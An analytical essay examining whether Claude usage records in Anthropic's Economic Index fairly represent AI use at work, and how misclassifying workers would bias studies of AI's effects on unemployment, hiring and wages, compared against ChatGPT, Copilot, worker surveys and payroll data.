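The Current Population Survey could reveal some of these losses, because interviewers ask wage and salary workers about their usual weekly earnings, including overtime, tips and commissions, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the earnings data exclude self-employed people, such as freelance translators, and interviewers don't ask unemployed people what they earned in their last job. If low-paid workers lost their jobs first, average pay among the remaining workers would rise even if nobody got a raise.

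Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, used data from the Anthropic Economic Index to study wages as well as employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, they applied difference-in-differences to 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Their study shows that researchers can use Claude data to study wages, whether or not its estimates are right.

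## How far Claude usage represents AI use at work

Relying on one company can bias the study only through the records used to sort workers into groups. *Learning curves*, Anthropic's Economic Index report of March 2026, acknowledges that Claude's work is "not broadly representative of the US economy" (Anthropic, 2026). Complete records from every AI company would not be representative either, because roofers and cooks do little that a language model can help with. The Forbes objection therefore depends on how the work people bring to Claude compares with the work they bring to AI systems in general.

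### What the Economic Index samples

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic randomly sampled one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records from November 13 to 20, 2025. The Claude.ai sample covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, which mostly serve individuals. It excluded Anthropic's plans for organizations, so an accountant who uses Claude through a company account would not appear in it.

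The study captures business use mainly through its API sample, which covers only requests sent directly to Anthropic. It would miss a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic drew the August 2025 sample, which the study also uses, only from customers who accounted for roughly half of direct API traffic. The study's usage data therefore omit a good deal of Claude use, as well as all use of rival systems. If large employers favor company accounts and outside cloud services, their clerical and professional work is the most likely to be missing.

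The API sample also counts requests rather than whole pieces of work. Each record is one request and its reply, with no link to the requests before and after it. This matters most for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which splits a piece of coding work into many small API calls. Anthropic says the Index labels these calls as distinct tasks, so an afternoon of programming can produce far more records than an afternoon of drafting letters.

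Because each sample has a fixed size, the Index gives shares of use, not totals. If use of Claude doubled or halved but the mix of work stayed the same, the figures would look the same. They therefore can't show what proportion of AI use at work Claude accounts for.

In the most recent report, from June, Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations continuously and including Cowork, an agent for office work. These changes should give a fuller picture of what people do with Claude, but they came after the labor study, and the data still don't cover other companies' products.

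### How conversations become work tasks

Anthropic uses Claude to match each anonymized transcript to an O*NET task and to classify its purpose as work, coursework or personal. In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal purposes. Among API records, 74% were for work.

By February 2026, personal use had risen to 42% and coursework had fallen to 12%. That leaves 46% for work, the same as in November. Anthropic attributes the shift partly to winter breaks at schools and universities and partly to new users with more casual interests. The study's method discards both personal use and coursework, so the shift between them is weak evidence that Claude data had become less useful for studying jobs, though the mix of tasks within work may have changed too.

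The filter depends on how accurately Claude identifies the purpose of a request. A request to rewrite a contract clause might come from a paralegal or from a tenant arguing with a landlord. Anthropic checked the Claude.ai classifications against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback, and checked the API classifications using internal and synthetic data. The company acknowledges that neither set fully represents real traffic and describes the results as directionally accurate, not exact. It also switched the classifying model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between August and November. The study combines both months, so two slightly different classifiers produced its usage data, though Anthropic has found that such switches usually have modest effects.

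Some outside evidence suggests that the records reflect real occupations reasonably well. Prompts for tasks that Claude matches to occupations with highly educated workers tend to take more years of schooling to understand. US states with a 1% higher share of computer and mathematical workers have, on average, 0.36% more Claude use per person, as one would expect if much of the recorded coding comes from people who program for a living.

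Outsiders can download the task-level data and recalculate the exposure scores, as several research groups have done, but they cannot check whether Claude labeled a conversation correctly. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each, but gave them only categories and percentages (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reports that poorly worded questions can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. Some questions worked well on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but gave misleading results on Claude's. Imperial College London audited the pilot's data for privacy, not accuracy.

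Anthropic controls these records and has a stake in the results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* points out that the company benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary, since this attracts users and investors. That is a good reason to want independent access to the data, but it isn't evidence that anyone has distorted them. The study found almost no effect on unemployment, and a company trying to make its technology look revolutionary would be unlikely to invent that result.

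### Claude beside ChatGPT, Copilot and a worker survey

The best benchmark for AI use at work is the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues use to ask workers about their use of any AI product. Each of its four waves between August 2025 and May 2026 covered about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. Bick and colleagues identified each worker's occupation, listed the ten most important tasks in that occupation, and asked which ones the worker performed and which they regularly did with AI. Unlike chat logs, the survey includes people who don't use AI. Participants come from a commercial online panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most workers, although their earnings, industries and working hours closely match those in government surveys.

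Microsoft has published a comparable study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to identify the work activities in 200,000 anonymized conversations with the company's assistant, Bing Copilot. OpenAI has released similar data on ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues include the ChatGPT data in their comparison but leave out Google's Gemini because its task-level data are not public.

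| Source | Sample | Period | Leading uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | 1 million conversations, 46% for work | November 2025 | Coding, about a third of conversations |
| Anthropic, API | 1 million records, 74% for work | November 2025 | Coding, about half of records |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Conversations with ChatGPT | Published 2025 | Writing and editing |
| Tomlinson and colleagues, Copilot | 200,000 conversations | September 2024 | Creating, processing and communicating information |
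| Bick and colleagues, worker survey | About 14,000 workers, users and non-users | August 2025 to May 2026 | Data analysis, interpretation and writing |

Coding dominates only the Claude data. Some of this difference may be due to timing rather than the choice of company, because the dates differ by more than a year and AI systems became much better at programming in that time. Still, a difference this large supports the suspicion that Claude attracts an unusually large share of programmers.

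Bick and colleagues compared how AI use was distributed across tasks in the three companies' records and the survey. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. This is evidence against treating Claude usage as typical. But the ChatGPT and Copilot records also differed from each other and from the survey, so using OpenAI's data instead of Anthropic's would not have solved the problem.

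Much of the disagreement seems to come from how conversations are labeled. A model that doesn't know the user's occupation tends to label conversations as generic activities, such as editing documents or gathering information. In the chat data, the ten most common activities account for 46% to 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey. The August 2026 version of the paper revises the share of workers in occupations that list document editing as a task from 1.6% to 2.4%, which is still far below that task's share of ChatGPT conversations. Most people who ask ChatGPT to edit a text are presumably writing reports, legal documents or research papers as part of another job.

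Newer products may make it harder to tell which jobs Claude is used in. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that roughly half of Cowork use is "the work around the work", tasks that are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's main responsibility. If an architect has Cowork organize a project folder, that use will probably be classified as a clerk's work.

### Do the sources rank occupations alike?

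Massenkoff and McCrory need the right occupations at the top and bottom of their ranking, but they don't need Claude's mix of tasks to match everyone else's exactly. To test such rankings, Yin and Ogut compared ten measures based on Claude or Copilot data, including the published observed exposure measure, with the rates at which workers in each occupation report using AI. The rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the occupations, were all 0.41 or lower.

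That correlation is low, but it probably makes the measures look worse than they are. Bick and colleagues' four survey waves cover 13,920 workers, an average of about 25 for each of the 553 occupations that Yin and Ogut study. With 25 people, an estimated adoption rate can easily be off by ten percentage points. Random errors of that size would lower the correlation even if the underlying rankings were identical.

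The exposure scores also count automated tasks, which a survey of workers' own AI use can miss. Suppose an insurer's software sends every incoming form to Claude, which enters the details in a database. The API records would contain thousands of data entry tasks, but the remaining clerks might truthfully tell an interviewer that they never use AI. Bick and colleagues find that clerical workers use AI less than capability ratings would predict, and suggest that limited technical skills or privacy rules may hold them back. Automation that doesn't involve the workers could also explain part of the gap. For a study of job loss, that automation matters more than whether clerks use chatbots themselves.

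Yin and Ogut also stress that no Claude or Copilot measure has a rank correlation above 0.33 with the number of people each occupation employs. This is less of a problem than they imply, because an exposure score should be high where AI can do much of the work, and there is no reason for that to be more common in large occupations than in small ones.

They then adjust the scores for how common each occupation is among a platform's users. Statistical assistants fall 340 places, while customer service representatives rise 145 and office clerks 132. These shifts don't apply directly to the study, because the adjustment suits a measure in which each additional conversation raises an occupation's score, and the study's measure, observed exposure, doesn't work that way.

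Their findings on stability over time are more worrying, because the study's main comparison depends on which occupations are in the top quarter of the exposure ranking. About 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter between the first Economic Index data, from December 2024, and the February 2026 data. Most of these moved to an adjacent quarter, however. Only 4.4% of occupations moved by two quarters or more, and the overall rank correlation between the two dates was still 0.85.

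Observed exposure may be steadier, since Anthropic found that nearly all the tasks in its February 2026 sample had already appeared in an earlier one. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks was 49%, almost unchanged. Both findings include tasks with far less use than the study's threshold requires, so they are only indirect evidence.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* calculated occupational exposure from both ChatGPT and Claude data. The ChatGPT scores clustered around the middle in a bell shape, while the Claude scores were skewed and covered a wider range. Part of the difference arises because the paper had data on 17,659 separate tasks for Claude but only broad categories of activity for ChatGPT, and averaging over broad categories pulls extreme scores toward the middle. The paper took the simple average of the two scores for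 each occupation, which Massenkoff and McCrory could also have tried.

### Programmers and managers

Concern about coding's large share of Claude usage dates back to the launch of the Economic Index. In February 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 37.2% of the sampled queries concerned computer and mathematical work, and said this could reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. Computer and mathematical occupations make up only 3.4% of US employment.

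The worker survey by Bick and colleagues found that computer-related occupations were among those with the highest AI adoption, along with management, business and finance. Programmers therefore probably belong near the top of any ranking of AI use, whichever company supplies the data. Claude's records may exaggerate coding's share of all AI use and still place programmers in the right group.

The greater risk is to the scores of occupations other than coding. Suppose that 40% of Claude's work records concern coding, compared with 10% for AI use in general. In a representative sample of the same size, other tasks would make up 90% of records instead of 60%, so each would have on average one and a half times as many. At that rate, a task with 70 records in the Claude data would have 105 and pass the threshold of 100. Claude's tilt toward coding thus makes the test somewhat stricter for lawyers,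 teachers and salespeople than balanced data would. How much this matters depends on how many tasks fall just short of the threshold.

The worker survey and the Claude data differ more clearly on managers. Managers are among the heaviest users of AI in the worker survey, but management tasks made up only 3% of Claude.ai traffic in late 2025 and 5% in February 2026. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic launched in April 2026, managers were 23% of respondents, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for writing, analysis and programming, which the Index counts under other occupations. Using several companies' chat logs would not correct this, because those logs usually lack the user's occupation too.

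### People who don't use AI

Chat logs also contain no information about workers who do a task without AI. The writer Dror Poleg, summarizing adoption data from Bick and co-authors, reports that nearly four in ten employed US adults surveyed in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from about three in ten in late 2024. Poleg adds that the share of working hours in which people use these tools is growing only slowly.

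Figures for businesses are lower. Anthropic cites a Census Bureau survey in which 9.7% of US firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in early August 2025, up from 3.7% in the fall of 2023. Adoption was about one in four in the information sector, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. The survey covers AI use in a firm's production, so it can miss employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative. The 9.7% figure is also more than a year old.

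Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Among tasks, fewer than 3% have an adoption rate of at least 50%, and none exceeds 70%. AI can therefore have changed one person's work but not that of someone else with the same job title.

A task can pass the study's threshold because a small minority of workers use Claude for it, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI. Adding ChatGPT and Copilot records to meet the Forbes objection would include more AI users, but it still would not show how many workers in the occupation use no AI. Only a survey of workers, or records from their employers, can supply that number.

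### AI porn, slop and spam

404 Media argues that Anthropic and other researchers ignore pornography and the mass production of low-quality content known as slop, two of the most popular uses of AI. It says this material floods search results and social media, and so takes income from journalists, artists, musicians, adult performers and small businesses. It concludes that a study of the labor market should not extrapolate from one tool to every other, though it acknowledges that people may use Claude more for conventional work than they use other systems.

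The examples point to a limit of any measure built from work tasks. A newspaper can lose readers to machine-written articles without anyone in the newsroom using AI. The conversations in which a spammer generated those articles might count toward writers' tasks and raise writers' score, but only if the spammer used Claude.

Data from other chatbots would fix only part of this. According to 404 Media, many of the most popular generative AI websites focus explicitly on pornography, and records from ChatGPT or Copilot would cover those sites no better than Claude's do. The article doesn't estimate how many jobs or how much income people have lost to these uses, so it shows that Claude's records are incomplete but not that the omission changes the study's results.

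### Is one company's data better than none?

A defender of the study can reply that even incomplete usage records improve on ratings of what AI could do. Using the worker survey, Bick and colleagues found that several sets of these exposure ratings accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Even the best ratings left about half of the variation unexplained, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

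The same numbers also pose a problem for the defender. Capability ratings that explain 53% of the variation in adoption have a correlation of about 0.73 with it, well above the 0.41 that Yin and Ogut report as the maximum for measures based on Claude or Copilot. The comparison is rough because the two papers calculate their correlations differently, and possibly on different samples, but it suggests that good capability ratings are at least as useful as one company's logs for predicting which occupations' workers use AI. The logs' advantage is that they can distinguish tasks that people delegate completely from tasks that they do with Claude's help. Worker surveys are poorly suited to detecting complete delegation, as the insurance example shows.

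In its September 2025 report, Anthropic observed that the mix of occupations was in many cases reasonably similar on Claude.ai and the API, even though they serve different customers. It took this as a sign that people's use depends mainly on what the models can do, and less on the particular product. If that were true, competing models with similar abilities would attract similar work.

The evidence for this is weak. The same report shows that educational tasks make up 12.3% of Claude.ai use but only 3.6% of API use. More importantly, both products run on Claude, so a reputation for good coding would affect the use of both equally. Writing is prominent in ChatGPT's records, which suggests that the results depend on which company's data is used.

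Bick and colleagues propose replacing measures derived from chats with their own public adoption figures. They list Massenkoff and McCrory's paper among those whose exposure measures are probably inaccurate because they rely on chats. Their criticism best fits measures that score an occupation by its share of conversations, which observed exposure does not do. Still, their survey offers a practical test that covers every AI tool. Researchers could keep Anthropic's data on automated use and use workers' answers to identify which tasks people already do with AI.

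Anthropic's own survey only mildly supports its ranking of occupations by observed exposure. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users in many countries what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked their answers to samples of their sessions. Occupations with higher observed exposure tended to have higher answers, but the answers were systematically higher than the observed scores. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the survey reaches heavy users and because not everyone in an occupation performs every task on its list. Use of rival systems could also contribute, but the result cannot establish that, because the question was about what AI could do, not what respondents use it for.

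Every survey respondent used Claude, and Anthropic states that they do not represent the general population. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, and only 12% of the linked sample were women. The workers the study classes as most exposed are more likely than others to be women. If Claude's users as a whole have a similar gender mix, men supplied most of the records used to estimate how exposed those women's jobs are.

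## How gaps in the usage data would change the results

Gaps in the Claude data can distort the employment results only by putting workers in the wrong group, which economists call misclassification. For example, an office clerk's employer might use a rival's chatbot. If Anthropic has too few records of her tasks, the study counts her as unexposed. If she then loses her job because of AI, she raises unemployment in the group meant to show what happens without AI.

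### How misclassification shrinks an effect

In the simplest case, every worker is either truly exposed to AI or not. AI raises unemployment among truly exposed workers by T percentage points and affects nobody else. Let e be the truly exposed share of the most exposed group, z the truly exposed share of the zero-exposure group, and c the change in unemployment that both groups would have had anyway. Unemployment then rises by c + eT in the most exposed group and by c + zT in the zero-exposure group, so the measured gap is

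D = (c + eT) − (c + zT) = (e − z) × T.

With perfect sorting, e is 1, z is 0, and the measured gap equals the true effect. But if 95% of the most exposed group (e = 0.95) and 20% of the zero-exposure group (z = 0.20) are truly exposed, a true effect of 1.2 points produces a measured gap of only (0.95 − 0.20) × 1.2 = 0.9 points. The study can detect a gap of about 1 point, so it would just miss this effect, though it would have found it with perfect sorting.

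The table repeats the calculation for other invented shares. The last column is the 1-point detection limit divided by e − z.

| Truly exposed, most exposed group | Truly exposed, zero-exposure group | Measured gap if the true effect is 1.2 points | Smallest true effect the study could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
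| 70% | 40% | 0.4 | 3.3 |

Moderate errors therefore matter only for effects close to the detection limit. A true effect of 3 points, enough to double unemployment among exposed workers, would go undetected only if the sorting were so poor that the two shares differed by less than a third.

Negi and Negi (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, derive the same factor for differences that the treatment did not cause. If unemployment among truly exposed workers would have risen faster even without AI, misclassification multiplies that difference by e − z too. Misclassification therefore shrinks differences that AI did not cause as well as real effects, as long as the errors are unrelated to how the workers would have fared.

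### When AI affects the two groups differently

The formula also assumes that AI does the same harm to truly exposed workers in both groups. Without assumptions about the errors, the estimate can have the wrong sign, according to *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022). For example, AI might raise unemployment by only 0.3 points among the 95% of the most exposed group who are truly exposed, but by 2 points among the 20% of the zero-exposure group who are. The measured gap would be 0.285 − 0.4, or about −0.1 points, as if AI had protected exposed workers. For this to happen, rival products would have to raise unemployment far more among kitchen and workshop workers than language models do among office workers.

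If a survey supplied e and z, researchers could also divide the measured gap by the difference between them to recover the true effect (0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2). *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) shows that when the treated share of the comparison group changes over time, this popular method works only if the treatment has the same effect on the newly treated in both groups. *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences* (2026) adds that the effect must also stay constant over time. Neither condition is plausible here, because a cook who asks a chatbot for menu ideas doesn't face the same risk as a programmer who hands over whole programs, and the models have improved every year. The correction can therefore give only a rough idea of the size of the error.

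### How many workers are in the wrong group?

The zero-exposure group includes cooks, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics. An occupation scores above zero if at least one of its feasible tasks has enough Claude records. Missing data from a rival product could therefore place an occupation in this group wrongly only if that product had almost all the AI use for every feasible task. This could happen in a small, specialized trade but is unlikely in a large office occupation.

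Survey data support the same conclusion. Yin and Ogut reproduce rates from a late-2024 survey by Bick and co-authors, which asked workers whether they had used generative AI at work in the past month. The rate was 11.9% in a broad group of service jobs that includes food preparation, and 20.4% in blue-collar jobs, including repair work. AI use has grown since then, but using a chatbot once a month doesn't mean AI does much of the job. 20% of the zero-exposure group could be truly exposed only if most of these occasional users were as exposed as programmers. The survey can't rule out exposure through systems that workers don't operate themselves, such as automated ordering in a restaurant.

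Ratings that use no Claude records suggest a still lower figure. Using Eloundou and co-authors' ratings, Mouchel and colleagues calculate that only 4.7% of workers in the lowest-paid fifth are in occupations with exposure above 0.5. Both the lowest-paid fifth and the zero-exposure group consist largely of people in low-paid manual and service work, though the two groups are not the same. If z is about 5% and e is 95%, the smallest detectable effect rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 points.

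The value of e is harder to estimate, because "truly exposed" has no agreed definition. In the version of their index that uses no Claude data, Mouchel and colleagues count from 13.9 million to 48.7 million US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. The count depends on how much weight they give to speedups that would require further software or integration.

A stricter definition would count only people who use AI themselves. In late 2024, 47.9% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations used AI, compared with 18.5% in office and administrative support. AI would have to raise unemployment among users by 5 percentage points for the study to detect the effect if 35% of the most exposed group and 15% of the zero-exposure group used it. This doesn't make the unemployment result wrong, because the result describes the average for each group, including people who don't use AI.

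Mistakes about moderately exposed jobs distort the results less, because the main comparison leaves out the middle 45% of workers. If law firms use specialized services instead of Claude, paralegals might be placed in the middle group when they belong in the most exposed one. The main comparison would then miss any jobs they lost to AI, though the zero-exposure group would be unaffected. Because the most exposed group always contains a quarter of workers, people in some less exposed occupation would take their place. If these replacements made up a fifth of the group and AI affected them half as much as the rest, a true effect of 1.2 points would be measured as about 1.1.

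Changing the cutoff partly tests for this kind of error. Massenkoff and McCrory widened the exposed group from the top quarter of workers to the top half, which brought in many occupations that might have just missed the first cutoff, and they still found no rise in unemployment.

Gaps in Anthropic's records can put workers in the wrong group only if the share of AI use that is missing varies by task, as with coding. If Anthropic recorded one in ten uses of AI in every task, its fixed-size samples would have the same mix of tasks as complete records, and no worker would change groups.

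### Could a technology slump look like an AI effect?

Most of the errors described so far would hide an effect of AI, but Claude's disproportionate use for coding could create a false one. Hiring in the US technology industry slowed in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and a tax change that year stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. These changes came close to the release of ChatGPT. If technology workers dominate the most exposed group, the hiring slowdown could look like an effect of AI.

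The size of the most exposed group limits this danger. The group contains 25% of US workers, while computer and mathematical occupations employ about 3.4%. Even if every computer worker belonged to the group, they would make up only about one in seven of its members. A slump that raised their unemployment by 3 points would add about 0.4 points to the measured gap. Without any AI effect, their unemployment would have to rise by more than 7 points to produce a detectable gap of 1 point. However, technology companies also employ recruiters, marketers and support staff, so a slump could affect more of the group than this calculation assumes.

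A technology slump also cannot explain why the study found so little change in unemployment, because it would have pushed the estimate up. It could, however, explain part of the decline in hiring. If computer jobs accounted for one in seven of the exposed jobs that young people start, a halving of computer hiring would reduce job starts in the whole group by about 7%, half of the 14% decline that Massenkoff and McCrory report. Their finding of no decline among workers over 25 does not rule out a slump, because new graduates are hurt most when a company stops recruiting.

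Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to test whether the result holds without technology jobs. They grouped occupations into fifths using Eloundou and co-authors' exposure ratings, then compared employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth. Neither removing computer occupations nor adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed this gap much. Removing technology companies narrowed it slightly, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to about 15 points.

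Education made a much larger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap fell to about 9 points and was only weakly significant. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The gap may have shrunk because something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates.

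The timing gives some support to an AI effect. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and had roughly returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, which the end of a pandemic boom alone should not have caused. But the earlier swing shows that these occupations can diverge sharply for reasons unrelated to language models.

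According to the research organization Equitable Growth, a tracker of unemployment insurance claims in California found increases among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, had jobs in San Francisco or worked in technology. AI could produce this pattern, but so could a technology slump, and the tracker's creators say other influences on the economy may be responsible.

### What happens with other exposure measures?

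The most direct test of the Forbes objection is to replace the Claude data and see whether the results change. Yin and Ogut come closest to running that test. Using 13.1 million observations from 2015 to 2024 from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, they ran a difference-in-differences analysis of employment and repeated it with different exposure scores. They treated 2023 and 2024 as the years after ChatGPT's release. The table shows how employment changed for each additional standard deviation of exposure, a measure of how much exposure varies across occupations.

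| Source of exposure scores | Change in employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory's published scores | −0.14 |
| Claude.ai, December 2024 | −0.12 |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | −0.22 |
| Claude API, February 2026 | −0.15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.19 |

Yin and Ogut stress that the largest of these estimates is 1.9 times the smallest, even though each person's employment history was the same in every estimate. That spread is a serious problem for anyone who wants a precise figure. It matters less for the question of whether AI has caused large job losses, because all the estimates are negative and small. Even if the most exposed group scored three standard deviations above the zero-exposure group, the estimates would imply an employment loss of only 0.3 to 0.7 points. The Copilot estimate is about a third larger than the one from the published scores, so relying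 on Claude data may slightly understate the loss. Some of the variation comes from differences in the samples, because some scores could be matched to fewer occupations than others.

Two of their other results look more damaging. When they rebuilt the published measure separately for each Claude product, the estimates were negative with Claude.ai data and positive with API data. But none of the positive estimates was distinguishable from zero, and Massenkoff and McCrory combine the two products. The estimates were again negative with combined data from August or November 2025.

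Yin and Ogut also repeated the analysis with scores adjusted for how common each occupation is among a platform's users. This reduced the estimate based on the published scores by 93%, while a similar adjustment reduced the Copilot estimate by 42%. They conclude that the original estimate mostly reflects who uses Claude. The 93% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the adjustment lowers occupations' scores for extra conversations, most of which hadn't raised their observed exposure.

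Their results for young people are less reassuring. Among workers under 25, higher exposure was associated with higher employment when they used the published scores, but with lower employment when they used Copilot data. This was one of 75 combinations of subgroup and measure, so some disagreement is likely by chance. The data also end in 2024, when the decline in young people's job starts first became visible. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on Claude data alone for this age group.

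Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide stronger evidence on young workers, because their records run to June 2026. They repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures, including one based on Copilot conversations and several that use no chatbot records. In each case, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed. Grouping occupations by Claude use produced a similar pattern. The decline, whatever its cause, therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's data.

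*AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, examined several labor market outcomes using five exposure measures from four papers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it among the studies that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. It could not test Anthropic's observed exposure measure, which was introduced later.

The choice of data matters much more for the link with official job projections, which Massenkoff and McCrory present as partial validation of their measure. Yin and Ogut found that projected ten-year job growth was 0.7 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of observed exposure. With Copilot data, it was 1.5 points lower. But with the share of workers who report using AI, it was 1.67 points higher. The projections therefore can't show that Claude data identify the jobs most at risk, since another reasonable measure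 of AI use gives the opposite result.

Rebuilding the groups with ChatGPT data would be harder, because OpenAI's public figures cover only 41 broad work activities, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. Some workers might change groups because the data are less detailed, even if people used both systems in the same way.

Massenkoff and McCrory list three checks on their unemployment result: varying the cutoff, looking at young workers separately, and using insurance claims instead of survey answers. They don't list a test that uses another company's data or one that excludes technology jobs. The update that Lichtenberg reported in July used newer employment figures but still grouped workers by the tasks that Claude automates, so it would repeat any misclassification in the original. Copilot scores for individual occupations already exist and the CPS is public, so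 Anthropic or anyone else could rerun the unemployment comparison using groups that don't depend on Claude data.

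## What other data show about jobs, hiring and wages

If relying on Claude data misled Massenkoff and McCrory about employment, studies that use other data should reach different conclusions. Researchers at Stanford and Yale have examined jobs and hiring, mostly without Claude data. Anthropic's March study did not examine wages. The most direct attempt to do so comes from the investment firm Apollo, but it took its exposure scores from Claude usage.

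### Total employment

If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, occupations whose work it can do would make up a shrinking share of employment. The Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, tracks the mix of occupations, which requires no exposure scores. If clerks fell from 10% of all workers to 8% while nurses rose from 5% to 7%, for example, the mix would have shifted by 2 percentage points, whatever the cause.

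Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the researchers' first results, which show a broadly stable labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was in wide use at work. The researchers also found no link between employment or unemployment and their measures of AI exposure, automation and augmentation. The finding about the mix of occupations doesn't rely on Claude data, but this one probably does, because Anthropic sorts Claude conversations into automation and augmentation.

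A later Yale analysis compared AI with the arrival of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the change in the months after AI's launch was modest, though somewhat sharper than in those earlier cases, and that AI was altering the content of jobs more than eliminating them.

The occupational mix misses some changes in employment, though. If every occupation lost 5% of its jobs, all the shares would stay the same. The mix also wouldn't change if a software company stopped hiring beginners and hired the same number of experienced programmers instead.

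Payroll records also show little sign of general job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. They ranked occupations using Eloundou and co-authors' ratings, not Claude usage. Their sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and such firms may grow faster than average, so the 6% is probably too high for the economy as a whole. The small difference between the two figures is still informative.

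Anthropic's July update again relied on Claude data. McCrory, who heads the company's economics team, repeated the unemployment comparison with newer government figures and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Lichtenberg reports no margin of error for the new comparison, so it is hard to tell whether it could detect a smaller effect than the original could. McCrory also noted that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and that employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades.

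McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. That forecast contrasts with a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

The Forbes objection applies more strongly to part of McCrory's explanation than to his unemployment figures. He argues that AI has not replaced more workers because there is no occupation in O*NET for which Claude handles every task. Another company's system might handle some of the remaining tasks, and Anthropic's records would not include that work.

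### Fewer jobs for young people

The clearest sign of trouble in the March study was the fall in young people's job starts. The Stanford payroll study covers far more young workers, using data from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, which the researchers filled in from the same worker's other records where possible.

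In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. This estimate adjusts for changes that affected each firm as a whole. If a bank cuts hiring in every department because interest rates have risen, the adjustment removes that cut and leaves only the difference between the bank's more and less exposed jobs. Without the adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% from late 2022 to September 2025, while older workers' employment in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%.

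The August 2026 version gives a figure of 19%, but the two percentages measure different things. The newer one makes no adjustment for firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the first group had grown as fast as the second, its employment would have reached 110% of the starting level. It was actually at 89%, and

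1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19.

By this simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in eleven months.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that after they improved their data processing, the estimates that adjust for firms still pointed to a decline but depended more on how they set up the calculation. Those estimates were meant to rule out the possibility that young people in exposed jobs simply worked for struggling firms. The new measure, the 19% figure, is easier to understand but does less to rule that out.

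Hiring accounts for the gap. Since 2022, young people have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoffs on any significant scale would have had the opposite effect. But the rate at which firms hire young people has diverged between the two groups of occupations, which matches what Massenkoff and McCrory found in the CPS.

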